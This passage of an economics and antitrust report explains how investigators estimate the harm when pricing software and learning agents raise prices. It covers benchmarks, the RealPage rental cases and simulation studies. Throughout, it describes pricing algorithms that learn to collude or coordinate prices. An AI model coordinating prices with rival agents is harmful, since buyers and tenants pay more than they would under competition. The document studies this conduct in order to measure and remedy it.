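Contamination is possible here too. If a tenth of the stations in the comparison group had actually adopted the software and raised their margins by 28%, a simple comparison would show an increase of about 25%. Stations without the software may also have raised their prices to match a neighbour that had it. Both problems would make the effect look smaller than it was.

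### Simulating the market

When there is no suitable period or market to compare with, investigators can build a model of the market and calculate the but-for price. The European Commission illustrates the procedure with a cartel of chocolate makers:

1. Estimate how sales of each chocolate respond to its own price and to the prices of the others.
2. Choose a model of how the firms compete without a cartel, and check it against data from a period when there was none.
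3. Update the costs to those of the cartel period, for example by adding 10% to the price of cocoa.
4. Calculate the prices at which each firm would have maximised its own profit, and subtract them from the prices buyers paid.

The crucial assumption is in the second step. In the running example, assuming that firms compete on prices rather than quantities lowers the but-for price from 40 to 10 and raises the overcharge on 52 units from 416 to 1,976.

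Earlier prices can help decide between the two models. When the managers ran the firms at a cost of 25, competition on quantities would have led to a price of 50 and competition on prices to a price of 25. They charged 50, so the quantity model fits. This assumes the managers were competing. If they set prices under an understanding with each other, they could also have charged 50, and using the quantity model would build their cooperation into the benchmark. To tell these cases apart, the investigator needs evidence beyond the price level, such as how prices reacted when a firm expanded or a new one arrived.

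Some simulations avoid much of the work by modelling prices both with and without the cartel. They use the monopoly price as the price during the cartel and a model of competition to estimate the price without it. Here that would give an overcharge of 55 − 40 = 15, almost double the real one. Cartel prices often fall short of the monopoly price because each member is tempted to cheat, so the CNMC treats the result as an upper limit.

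An even simpler method adds a reasonable profit margin to the cost of a unit, but it is hard to decide what margin is reasonable. The managers made 25 a unit, and adding that to the agents' cost of 10 gives a but-for price of 35. But the managers' price was also twice their cost, and doubling the agents' cost gives 20. Both estimates are too low. Without cooperation, the true margin would have been 30 and the price 40, because two competing firms make more profit on each unit when their costs fall.

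Because there are many ways to go wrong, it is sensible to use more than one method. If two methods disagree, the CNMC advises finding out why before choosing between them or combining them, and warns against simply averaging the results. It also cautions against applying the average overcharge from past cartels to a new case. This caution is especially relevant to AI agents, because those cartels consisted of people.

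According to the European Commission, European courts had by 2011 mostly compared averages and made little use of statistical models. Some then deducted a "safety discount" to allow for uncertainty, which protects defendants from paying too much but leaves the average buyer with too little. Spanish law presumes that cartels cause harm unless the defendant proves otherwise, and it lets a court estimate the amount when a precise figure is practically impossible. Both rules help buyers, but the presumption may not apply if a court would not call the agents' cooperation a cartel.

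### If the sellers would have coordinated anyway

Even without an agreement, firms that watch each other closely may keep prices high, which economists call tacit collusion. Bichler and colleagues note that this is legal in most jurisdictions if the firms don't communicate. A defendant can therefore argue that the but-for world should include tacit collusion.

In the version of the example with pooled data, the agents would have charged 44 without the pooling, by reacting to each other. If pooling is the only illegal part, buyers can claim 216. This correctly measures the effect of the pooling, although the same figure was an underestimate when it came from the contaminated comparison market, with purchases no longer made included. Buyers have still lost 448 compared with agents that don't cooperate at all. The other 232 is a real loss to outsiders for which the law may offer no compensation.

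This argument is easy to abuse. A repeated game can have an equilibrium at almost any price, so a defendant can find a model in which its agents would have reached a price of 48 lawfully. A court should ask for evidence about these particular sellers, such as prices from similar markets without pooled data or results from running copies of the agents without that data.

Tacit collusion can also make prices from after a cartel ended a poor benchmark. The European Commission warns that former members may use what they learned about one another to keep coordinating without breaking the law. Later prices are then higher than they would have been if the cartel had never existed, so comparing cartel prices with them gives only a minimum estimate of the harm.

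Firms may also have a reason unrelated to coordination to keep prices high after a cartel ends. The economist Joseph Harrington showed in 2004 that if a court will use those later prices as its benchmark, firms facing a claim for damages can reduce what they owe by charging more.

The incentive to keep prices high after cooperation ends can be very strong. Suppose a court measures the overcharge by comparing the rounds in which the two agents cooperated with an equal number of later rounds, and each firm must pay half of it. If both firms keep selling 26 units a round, the price stays at 48 and they owe nothing. If one firm switches to its best reply of 32 units, it earns an extra 36 a round, but the price falls to 42. The court then finds an overcharge of 6 on each of the 52 units sold in every earlier round. The firm's half is 156 a round, more than four times its gain.

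Neither firm would want to sell more in these conditions, even if each cared only about its own profit and neither made any threat. The price would stay at 48 until the comparison period ended, so a before-and-after study would find no harm. A court can remove this incentive by taking its benchmark from before the cooperation, adjusted for costs, or from a market where the defendants don't sell.

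## Rental-pricing software under different benchmarks

Markets where the defendants don't sell are hard to find when landlords across the country use the same software. RealPage, an American company, sells programs that recommend rents. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found landlords using such programs in all fifty metropolitan areas they studied. By 2019, the share of apartment buildings using them ranged from 3% in Milwaukee to 44% in Raleigh-Durham.

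Rental-pricing programs forecast demand, estimate how sensitive tenants are to rent, and suggest a price for each type of apartment. Managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of the suggestions. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, alleging that it used landlords' non-public lease data to recommend rents to their competitors. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), the plaintiffs also alleged that RealPage pushed customers to accept recommendations automatically and made them give a business reason for refusing one.

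The outsiders here are mainly tenants. A program could recommend the rent that earns one building the most, given what other buildings charge, or the rents that earn the most for all its customers combined. RealPage hasn't published its formula, so Calder-Wang and Kim had to infer which kind of rent landlords were charging from data on rents and vacancies.

### Higher rents without coordination

Pricing software can raise rents in a boom even if every landlord is competing, because it responds sooner when demand grows. Suppose demand in the running example rises from P = 100 − Q to P = 124 − Q. The one-shot Nash price rises from 40 to 48, with each firm selling 38 units. Two firms slow to react would still be charging 40. The table compares these slow firms with quicker ones that have the same cost of 10.

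| Demand | Slow firms | Quick firms that compete | Quick firms at the joint-profit maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (P = 76 − Q) | 40 | 32 | 43 |
| Normal (P = 100 − Q) | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| Strong (P = 124 − Q) | 40 | 48 | 67 |

When demand is strong, quick firms that compete charge 8 more than slow ones, the same increase that cooperation caused in the original example. Buyers lose 640 compared with the slow firms' price, but none of that loss comes from cooperation.

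To separate the effect of quick pricing from that of cooperation, an investigator needs the one-shot Nash price at current demand. That price is 48 in the strong market, so a price of 48 there shows no harm from cooperation. A comparison with slow firms can't separate the two effects in a boom, because quick pricing and cooperation both raise prices then. The comparison is more useful in a slump, when quick firms that compete charge less than slow firms, and firms that fully cooperate charge more.

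Calder-Wang and Kim collected annual rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019, for a sample that reached 37,216 buildings by 2019. They used old surveys, press releases and social media to work out when each management company had adopted a pricing program. They then used difference-in-differences to compare users with non-users in the same city and quality range.

In 2009, during the recession, landlords who used the software charged about 4% less than non-users. By 2015 they charged 2.7% more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. The fall in rents during the recession is good evidence that the software made landlords respond faster. The evidence that it also filled more apartments is weaker. Users' occupancy was 0.4 points higher in 2009, but that difference could be due to chance, and an analysis designed to account for landlords' reasons for adopting the software showed no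 increase.

### Testing for joint pricing

The higher rents in good years could have come from faster pricing, coordination or both. Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination in two other ways.

They first compared neighbourhoods where different shares of apartments were priced with the same software. If the software only speeds up pricing, wider use should move users' rents and occupancy in the same direction, up in a boom and down in a slump. If landlords are pricing jointly, wider use should raise rents and lower occupancy, because tenants have fewer independent landlords to turn to.

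They found the second pattern. When the share of apartments using YieldStar, RealPage's main program at the time, was 10 percentage points higher, its users' rents were about 0.4% higher and their occupancy was 0.4 percentage points lower. The pattern was similar for Lease Rent Options (LRO), a competing program that RealPage bought in 2017. Rents at buildings using one program didn't clearly depend on how many buildings used the other program. But costs could also explain the pattern if they were rising fastest where the software was spreading.

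To account for costs, the study estimated a model of how tenants in ten cities choose apartments. It used the model to test whether each landlord sets rents to maximise its own profit, or whether landlords using the same program set rents to maximise their combined profit. A single price can't show which theory is right, because either can fit it if the investigator assumes the right cost.

The test therefore looks at how implied costs vary:

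1. Use the demand model to calculate the markup that each theory predicts for each apartment.
2. Subtract the markup from the actual rent to get the cost that the theory implies.
3. Check whether the unexplained part of that cost is related to things that should affect only markups, such as how similar nearby competing buildings are.

If the theory is right, there should be no such relationship, because a building doesn't become more expensive to run when the one across the street has similar apartments.

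From 2009 to 2017, joint pricing fit the data significantly better than independent pricing among YieldStar users, and separately among LRO users. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. That makes the results within each group more convincing, because a fault in the model that made all landlords look coordinated would probably have made the two groups appear to coordinate with each other too.

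Some evidence is less favourable to the coordination theory. When RealPage bought LRO, the combined company's share grew much more in some places than in others, yet Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect on rents in the following year. They think the most likely reason is that RealPage kept the two programs separate, but they acknowledge that the result would also fit a market without coordination.

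The test also shows only which of two theories fits better, not how landlords arrived at their rents. A program that underestimated how many tenants would leave after a rent increase could recommend rents close to the joint-profit level without any cooperation.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing raised markups by an average of $24.90 a month in 2019, or 1.4% of the average rent. They estimate that the increase would have been $53.10 if RealPage had coordinated the users of both programs. They put the national cost at $1.5 billion a year, but $24.90 a month for each of the 4.2 million apartments they count comes to about $1.26 billion.

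### The White House estimate

The Council of Economic Advisers estimated a much higher figure, $70 a month or 4% of rent in 2023, for a total of $3.8 billion. Its but-for world also keeps the software and removes only the coordination. Unlike Calder-Wang and Kim, who tested whether landlords were coordinating, the Council assumed that they were, partly because of the pair's earlier work, and calculated what the coordination would have cost.

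The calculation depends on the elasticity of demand, here the percentage of tenants that landlords lose if they raise rents by 1%. A landlord that maximises profit sets its rent so that

(rent − marginal cost) / rent = 1 / elasticity

In its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), the Council takes two elasticities from a 2024 draft by Calder-Wang and Kim: 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all apartments together. It assumes that the elasticity for a group of coordinating landlords falls linearly from the first figure to the second as the group's share of the market grows.

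Suppose landlords with a quarter of a city's apartments all use one program and charge $1,800 a month. Their elasticity as a group is 4.79 − 0.25 × (4.79 − 1.93), or about 4.08, which implies a marginal cost of $1,358. If they had the same marginal cost but priced independently, each would face an elasticity of 4.79 and charge $1,717. The coordination costs each tenant $83 a month.

This result is sensitive to the elasticities, which Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised to about 3 and 1.3. With the revised figures, the same calculation gives $149, but their own estimate, which uses the full demand model, is only $24.90. The straight-line shortcut probably explains much of the gap between the two studies, so $24.90 is the better estimate, although it covers an earlier year and only ten cities.

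Both studies describe their figures as likely lower bounds because the figures leave out tenants in buildings without the software. Landlords of those buildings can also charge more when their competitors do, as outside suppliers did in the lift cartel. But the figures are lower bounds only if the rest of the analysis is right. For example, if the software's users weren't coordinating, the harm from coordination was zero. The Council also acknowledges that if landlords would have coordinated without the software, the cost shouldn't be attributed to the software.

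### Full buildings and shared data

Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that coordination could never have raised rents much. They reason that a landlord with no empty apartments can't take in tenants who leave a more expensive building. When most buildings are nearly full, landlords already face little competition from one another, so they gain little by coordinating. Average US occupancy was 94.3% in February 2026, and Doane and colleagues call the gain at that level "tiny".

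The same thing can happen in the running example. If neither firm could make more than 26 units, the price would be 48 even if they competed, so buyers who paid 48 would have lost nothing from cooperation. Full cooperation could raise the price by only 7, to 55, compared with 15 if the firms had no such limit.

Their benchmark is independent pricing by landlords who have a fixed number of apartments and don't know how many tenants will come. *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, the technical paper behind the article, simulates three kinds of landlords: those who know only their own occupancy, those who know everyone's, and those who maximise their joint profit. Sharing occupancy data made competition stronger, because landlords could cut rents when their rivals had empty apartments. Without the shared data, rents in the but-for world could therefore be higher than real rents, which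 would make the measured harm from sharing data negative.

This objection is serious because Calder-Wang and Kim's demand model lets tenants choose even a full building, although they do allow a building's costs to rise steeply as it fills up. However, the critique relies on simulations rather than estimates from actual rents, and two of its four authors, Froeb and Tschantz, have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. Doane and colleagues also argue that better forecasts should lead landlords to fill more apartments at lower rents. But Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords who used the software from 2012 to 2018 had higher rents and emptier buildings, although some of that difference could be due to non-users charging too little during the boom.

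The disagreement about size is fairly small. Doane and colleagues call the estimate of about 1.5% in Calder-Wang and Kim's 2024 draft the best in the published literature. Their objection is much harder to reconcile with the Council's 4%.

| Estimate | What it removes | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, users and non-users in 2009 | The software | Non-users' slower pricing | Users' rents about 4% lower |
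| Calder-Wang and Kim, users and non-users in 2015 | The software | Non-users' slower pricing | Users' rents 2.7% higher |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, joint and independent pricing in 2019 | Joint pricing among users of the same program | The software and its faster pricing | $24.90 a month, or 1.4% |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2023 | Joint pricing among users of the same program | The software and its faster pricing | $70 a month, or 4% |
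| Doane and colleagues, simulations | Joint pricing | Limited capacity and uncertain demand | Very small when buildings are nearly full |

None of these estimates shows how much of the increase could have come from shared information alone. Landlords who know more about demand may each choose a higher rent without coordinating. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose checking for this by working out which costs could explain the observed rents if each landlord maximised its own profit, whatever information it had. If no plausible cost can explain a rent this way, some form of coordination is a likelier cause than better information alone. This benchmark would be useful where sharing data is lawful but coordinating rents is not.

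### What the court cases have settled

The main RealPage cases ended without a court deciding whether the software raised rents. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to stop using competitively sensitive information to set rents, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) involved no trial and no admission of wrongdoing. Several landlords also settled. LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge approved the deal in June 2026 (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*). That July, the Justice Department explained its settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge, in a second *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

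*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved settlements worth almost $360 million in the renters' own class action. The settlements cover tenants who rented between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). If coordination cost these tenants $1.26 billion a year throughout that period, the settlements would equal about 4% of their losses. At the Council's $3.8 billion a year, the share would be little more than 1%. Both sides were also settling to avoid the risk of losing, so the amount is not an estimate of the harm.

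If the renters' case had gone to trial, the price effect would have mattered a lot. American courts treat straightforward price-fixing as illegal in itself, so plaintiffs don't have to show that it raised prices, except to claim damages. But *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the RealPage court chose the "rule of reason", partly because landlords had adopted the software at different times and hadn't handed all their decisions to it. Under that rule, plaintiffs have to show that the conduct harmed competition, and a credible but-for price is one of the best ways to do so.

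Plaintiffs need much less to start a case. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino-hotels, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to the same software vendor and accepted about 90% of its recommended rates. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. A year earlier, another appeals court had rejected a claim over Las Vegas hotels' use of the same software. The plaintiffs in that case hadn't alleged that the hotels pooled confidential data.

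The Third Circuit had to assume the allegations were true. Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) notes that the court did not decide how the software worked or whether anyone had broken the law. The plaintiffs could therefore proceed without estimating what rooms would have cost otherwise.

The plaintiffs allege that room rates rose while occupancy fell. This is hard to explain by growing demand, which would normally raise both. But it doesn't prove coordination, because higher costs could have the same effect, and so could good advice to a hotel that had been charging too little in order to stay full. To prove an overcharge, the plaintiffs will need to estimate what the hotels would have charged if each had used the software to compete.

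## Accounting for effects over time

A hotel can't sell tonight's empty room tomorrow, so it sets each night's rate with later bookings in mind. An investigator therefore has to look at more than one night to estimate what competing hotels would have charged. Most of the benchmarks described so far compare one round with another. This comparison can be wrong if the right comparison price changes from round to round, if prices take years to settle, or if high prices bring new sellers into the market.

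### Limited stock

Suppose the two firms in the running example have two days to sell a fixed stock. Demand is weak on the first day (P = 76 − Q) and strong on the second (P = 124 − Q). A firm incurs a cost of 10 for each unit it sells, and unsold units are worthless after the second day.

| | Price on day 1 | Price on day 2 | Consumer surplus, both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing, unlimited stock | 32 | 48 | 3,856 |
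| Competing, 48 units each | 44 | 60 | 2,560 |
| Full cooperation, 48 units each | 43 | 67 | 2,169 |

Competing firms that have 48 units each sell only 16 each on the first day, because the other 32 will fetch more on the second. This looks like holding back supply, even though the firms aren't cooperating. An investigator who ignored the stock limit would estimate the loss from full cooperation at 1,687, more than four times the true figure of 391.

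Checking for harm one day at a time is also misleading. On the first day, the cooperative price is slightly lower than the competitive one, because competing firms have a reason to save units for later, while a single owner, which would never sell all 96, does not. All the harm falls on people who buy on the second day.

*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) builds benchmarks of this kind for goods with a sell-by date, such as airline seats. Two sellers face the logit demand used by Calvano and colleagues for 20 rounds, with enough stock to sell 440 units a round. The competitive benchmark is a Nash equilibrium over all 20 rounds, in which neither seller can increase its total profit by changing its own pricing plan. The collusive benchmark is the plan that maximises the sellers' combined profit over the same period.

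No formula gives these prices, so Friedrich and colleagues calculate the competitive ones as if each seller chose all 20 prices in advance and planned to sell no more than it has. They use repeated best replies, as for a single round, and prove that the result is also an equilibrium when sellers can react to each other from round to round. If sellers don't discount later profits, the equilibrium price is the same in every round.

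The Nash price is 1.471 when stock is plentiful and 1.693 when it is limited to 440 units a round. The monopoly price is 1.925 in both cases. If stock fell to 365 units a round, the amount a monopolist would sell, the Nash and monopoly prices would be equal and cooperation could no longer raise the price. An investigator who used 1.471 as the benchmark for sellers with limited stock would give them a profit index of about 0.7 for charging 1.693, even though they were competing.

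Scarcity also changes how much harm a given index score represents. Going from the Nash price to the monopoly price costs buyers about half as much with 440 units a round as it does with unlimited stock. The two learning algorithms that Friedrich and colleagues tested had average scores of 0.43 and 0.23, and each score represents less harm than the same score in an ordinary logit market.

In theory, those programs shouldn't have colluded. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last round, so sellers should compete then. Since they will compete in the last round anyway, they can't use it to threaten punishment for a price cut in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The programs seem to have learned only part of this. Sellers using the second algorithm raised their prices gradually and undercut each other near the end.

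Sometimes the sellers create the shortage. If the two firms in the two-day example agreed to stock 48 units each when they would otherwise have stocked 60, the limit is part of their cooperation, and the right benchmark is competition with unlimited stock. Measured against that benchmark, buyers lose 1,296 even if the firms compete on both days. An investigator should find out who set the limit, and why, before treating it as a fact about the market.

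### Start-up costs

Whether a power plant runs in one hour affects its costs in later hours, because starting a generating unit typically costs between $100 and $7,000. Suppose a unit would lose $4,000 by running overnight and would cost $5,000 to restart in the morning. Its owner saves $1,000 by leaving it on. The price-taking benchmark that Borenstein and colleagues used in California assumes that a unit shuts down whenever the price doesn't cover its running cost, so it would count the $4,000 as waste.

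*Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets* (Mansur, 2007) estimated how much this matters in the market serving Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. Until April 1999, power companies there had to offer electricity at cost. Mansur used data from summer 1998 to estimate how each generating unit's output responded to prices and costs, including those in the surrounding hours and days. He then predicted what the units would have produced in summer 1999 if the companies had kept behaving the same way.

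| Production cost above the benchmark, summer 1999 | Usual benchmark | Mansur's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Using actual prices | $173 million (13%) | $43 million (3%) |
| Using estimated competitive prices | $256 million (21%) | $105 million (8%) |

The usual benchmark also shows a loss of $118 million, or 10%, in the summer of 1998, when the companies were still offering power at cost. It assumes that units started up about 12 times a month, when they actually started about 5 times. Most of the loss it shows for 1999 is therefore probably an error in the benchmark. Subtracting the 1998 figure from the 1999 one leaves $55 million, fairly close to Mansur's $43 million, although the subtraction works only if the error stays the same size. If a market has had a period when sellers were known to be competing, testing the benchmark on that period is a good check.

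These figures measure wasted production costs, which are a loss to society. The amount buyers overpaid is separate and larger. Mansur estimated it at $182 million for the spot market alone, which handled only 10% to 15% of sales. Start-up costs affect that estimate less predictably, because they raise the competitive price in some hours and lower it in others.

Start-up costs tend to raise the benchmark price when plants run for only a few hours. A unit that costs $5,000 to start and sells 500 megawatt-hours before shutting down has to earn $10 per megawatt-hour above its running cost to break even. Jha and Leslie (2025), in *Start-up Costs and Market Power*, found that ignoring start-up costs overstates the profits from market power in a market where rooftop solar often displaces other generators during the day. But start-up costs can also create market power. Plants that shut down for the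 day have to pay to restart before they can compete in the evening, so competition weakens at sunset. A benchmark therefore has to include the cost of restarting but exclude any markup that plants can charge because their rivals are switched off.

### Inflation

Inflation moves the benchmark too. If costs and the amounts buyers are willing to pay all rise by 10% a year, the one-shot Nash price in the running example goes from 40 to 44 after one year and 48.40 after two. Agents that charged 48 throughout would harm buyers at first, but after two years their price would be slightly below the benchmark.

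There is weak evidence that inflation also makes pricing programs less competitive. Tinoco, Abeliuk and Ruiz del Solar (2025), in *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, simulated two sellers whose costs followed inflation data from ten countries. The average collusion index was 0.32 with inflation and 0.27 without it. They classify this difference as small, and it depends on benchmarks they adjusted to grow with inflation. Only 2 of 50 runs showed a seller cutting its price after its rival did.

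The programs also had to pick a margin over cost from 15 options about 18 percentage points apart, and they mostly chose 57%. With the product quality that Calvano and colleagues used, the one-shot Nash margin is 47%, which wasn't available. If two sellers both choose 57%, they score 0.34, and neither could earn more that round by switching to another available margin. (Tinoco and colleagues list a lower quality, but their scores don't fit it.) So the programs may have been playing a one-shot equilibrium all along, and inflation may only have led more of them to settle on the same margin.

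### Price cycles behind one average

Even when the benchmark is constant, the average price can misstate how much buyers lose. If the two agents in the running example alternate between prices of 40 and 56, the average price is 48, but consumer surplus averages 1,384 a round, compared with 1,352 at a constant price of 48. Buyers purchase more when the price is low, so they gain more in the cheap rounds than they lose in the expensive ones.

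Siegieda's *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion* examines the individual results behind the average in 1,000 simulated markets. In each market, two Q-learning programs took turns setting prices, and everyone bought from the cheaper seller, as in Maskin and Tirole's example. After the programs had settled, each seller earned an average of 0.109 a round. Siegieda's competitive benchmark is 0.061 and the monopoly profit is 0.125, so the average collusion index was 0.75.

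| How prices settled | Share of markets | Profit per seller | Average of the lower price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1/2, the monopoly price | 25.2% | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Fixed at 1/3 | 42.0% | 0.110 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Fixed at 2/3 | 3.3% | 0.111 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Cycles | 29.5% | 0.094 | 0.30 | at least 0.24 |

Siegieda reports the prices and profits, and consumer surplus can be calculated from the demand function. Sellers earned almost the same at a price of 1/3 as at 2/3, but buyers got four times as much surplus at 1/3, a difference that the collusion index does not show.

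In the cycles, sellers undercut each other until one jumped back to a high price. Siegieda warns that this looks like competition even though the average price is close to the monopoly level, and describes the harm to consumers as severe. But that average includes the more expensive seller's price, which nobody paid. The lower price averaged 0.30, so buyers paid less on average in the cycles than in any of the fixed-price groups, though still more than at the competitive benchmark.

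Steady prices aren't good evidence of harm either. In another version, where one of the two programs had no memory, every market settled on a fixed price, and 74% settled at 1/6, where consumer surplus is 0.35. A regulator examining only one market should calculate what its buyers paid in each round, because an average over many simulated markets may not resemble any of them.

### Programs that experiment in step

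The order in which programs try out prices can also keep prices high. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, studied two sellers whose programs act as if they had no rivals. Each program tracks its average profit at every price it has tried, adds a bonus for prices it has rarely used, and picks the price with the highest total. This is the UCB algorithm, which also kept prices high in the tests by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner.

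The sellers have no costs, and each sells

0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price

The one-shot Nash price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80.

When demand has little random noise, two identical programs get nearly the same results, so they try the same prices at the same time. If both charge 0.80, each earns 0.192. A seller that cut its price to 0.53 on its own would earn 0.256, but both programs test 0.53 in the same round, so each earns only 0.170 and goes back to 0.80. Neither program learns how many customers it could win by cutting its price alone.

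With a lot of noise, the programs get different results, their prices stop moving together, and prices end up near 0.40. At the opposite extreme, Hansen and colleagues prove that in a market with two possible prices and no noise, both sellers always charge the same price from the third round on, and the low price becomes increasingly rare. They also tested a simpler program that picks a price at random 1% of the time and otherwise charges the price with the best record. Prices then ended near 0.40 at every level of noise, which suggests that more random testing would fix the problem.

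Data on 830 Amazon products fit this explanation. The two leading sellers charged more, relative to other sellers, for the products with the steadiest demand than for the rest. However, Hansen and colleagues couldn't see the sellers' costs or tell which of them used algorithms, so this evidence is only suggestive.

At a price of 0.80, buyers lose 0.24 a round compared with the Nash price, the same as they would lose to a cartel charging 0.80.

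### Counting the learning period

Hansen and colleagues report prices from the last 1,000 of two million rounds. They suggest that a round might last 15 minutes. At that pace, the simulation would cover 57 years, and the reported prices only the final ten days. Real buyers would also pay the prices charged before then.

The learning period may be getting shorter. Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed 850,000 rounds, which would take 24 years at 15 minutes a round. That is a strong reason to doubt that they would ever learn to collude in a real market. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) shows that newer algorithms can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about 17 months. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had also learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. Where they hadn't, a seller still had little reason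 to cut its price, because it could typically gain only a few hundredths of a percent.

Leaving out the learning period can make the harm look larger or smaller than it was. In the market with limited stock, Friedrich and colleagues' programs competed at first, and their prices rose only later. Suppose the agents in the running example likewise charge 32 for one year and 48 for the next two, with each year counted as one round. Buyers gain 512 in the first year and lose 448 in each of the next two, so they lose 384 over the three years. An investigator who counted only the last two years, after prices had settled, would report a loss of 896.

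If the agents instead spend the first year at 60, buyers lose 1,000 in that year and 1,896 over all three years. Whether cooperation caused the first-year loss depends on how competing agents would have learned. If competing agents would also have spent a year at 60 before settling at 40, the loss from cooperation is still 896.

It is therefore better to compare one whole price history with another. In a simulation, the comparison with agents that can't react to each other should cover every round from the start. In a real market, the investigator can at least report the learning period separately, so a regulator can see how much of the loss would continue if nobody intervened.

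### Entry and investment

High prices can also change which firms are in the market and what they sell. *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars* (Fershtman and Pakes, 2000) used a computer model to compare an industry in which firms can collude with one in which they can't. Firms in the model can enter, leave and invest. The industry with collusion offered more products, and their quality was higher. Buyers often paid more there, but they had more consumer surplus than in the industry without collusion.

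Only the colluding industry had price wars. In an earlier version of the paper, Fershtman and Pakes explain that collusion is hard to sustain when one firm falls behind the others or a low-quality firm enters, because rivals then have a reason to cut prices and drive the weak firm out.

Their result shows that collusion can benefit buyers, but not how often it does. Quality would have to improve substantially for buyers to come out ahead. In the running example, suppose the extra profits at a price of 48 pay for an improvement that competing firms wouldn't have made. If the price stays at 48, every buyer has to value the improvement at 8 a unit just to bring consumer surplus back to 1,800.

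New sellers can also help buyers, especially if the coordination doesn't last. Suppose a third firm could enter with the same production cost of 10, but must pay 550 a year for a plant it can't resell. If all three firms competed, the price would be 32.5 and each would earn 506 a year before plant costs, so the third firm would stay out. If all three coordinated at a price of 48, each would earn 659. The third firm enters because it expects the coordination to last.

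The coordination collapses after three years, and the price falls to 32.5. The third firm regrets entering but keeps producing, because it has to pay for the plant either way and earning 506 a year is better than earning nothing. Consumer surplus is now 2,278 a year. Without coordination, the third firm would never have entered, and consumer surplus would have been 1,800 every year. Buyers therefore lose 448 in each of the first three years and gain 478 in every later year.

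To add these up, an investigator has to choose a yearly discount factor for buyers. If it is δ, their total gain is

478 × δ³/(1 − δ) − 448 × (1 + δ + δ²)

| | Discount factor of 0.9 | Discount factor of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the first three years | 1,214 | 981 |
| Gain in all later years | 3,485 | 547 |
| Net result for buyers | gain 2,271 | lose 434 |
| Net result if coordination lasts | lose 4,480 | lose 1,493 |

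Buyers break even at a discount factor of about 0.785, or an interest rate of 27% a year. At more ordinary rates they gain, so in this example the discount factor matters less than how long the coordination and the plant last. At a factor of 0.9, buyers still gain if the coordination collapses after six years but lose if it lasts seven. If it collapses after three years but the plant wears out after ten and the third firm then leaves, their gain falls from 2,271 to 604.

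If the coordination never collapses, buyers lose 448 every year. An investigator at the start wouldn't know whether it will collapse. At a discount factor of 0.9, buyers would break even on average if the chance of a collapse after three years were about two thirds. Their gain also depends on a mistake by the third firm, which would have stayed out if it had the same discount factor and had foreseen the collapse. Firms that have watched coordination break down in other markets may be less willing to build.

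Evidence from real cartels is less encouraging than Fershtman and Pakes's model. *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* (Otani, 2024) studies container shipping between 1973 and 1990, when shipping lines openly ran cartels. The cartels' profits encouraged firms to enter the industry and build ships. But Otani estimates that without the cartels, the combined surplus of customers and shipping lines would have been almost the same, and society would have been better off because it would have used fewer resources. The combined figure doesn't show how much customers alone lost.

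The example has the same kind of waste. Without coordination, buyers and firms together gain 3,600 a year. With it, they gain 2,778 a year while the coordination lasts and 3,247 a year after it collapses, net of the cost of the third plant. From the fourth year on, buyers are 478 a year better off, but the two original firms together earn 788 less and the third firm loses 44. Measured by total welfare, the coordination does harm every year, including the years when buyers gain.

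Recalculating the one-shot Nash price each year can also reverse the result for buyers. Compared with paying the three-seller price, buyers who pay 48 lose 926 a year until the coordination collapses, and nothing afterward. At a discount factor of 0.9, their total loss is 2,510, instead of a gain of 2,271. The loss of 926 is the right figure for a regulator deciding whether to stop the coordination now that the third plant exists. A benchmark for judging the coordination's effect from the beginning should leave out any firm that entered only because of the coordination.

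The total for all years also offsets some buyers' losses with other buyers' gains. Someone who bought only in the first three years paid 8 more per unit than they would have without coordination, and did not benefit from the later, lower prices. A court compensating those buyers shouldn't subtract what later buyers gained.

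## Reporting harm when several benchmarks are defensible

A court awarding compensation and a regulator considering a ban on the agents can correctly report different losses for the same market because they are answering different questions. Anyone measuring harm should therefore start by writing down the question they are trying to answer. The table matches each question to a benchmark and gives the result for the running example, where buyers pay 48.

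| Question | Benchmark | Benchmark price | Result at 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did coordination cause a loss? | The same agents without coordination | 40 | Buyers lose 448 |
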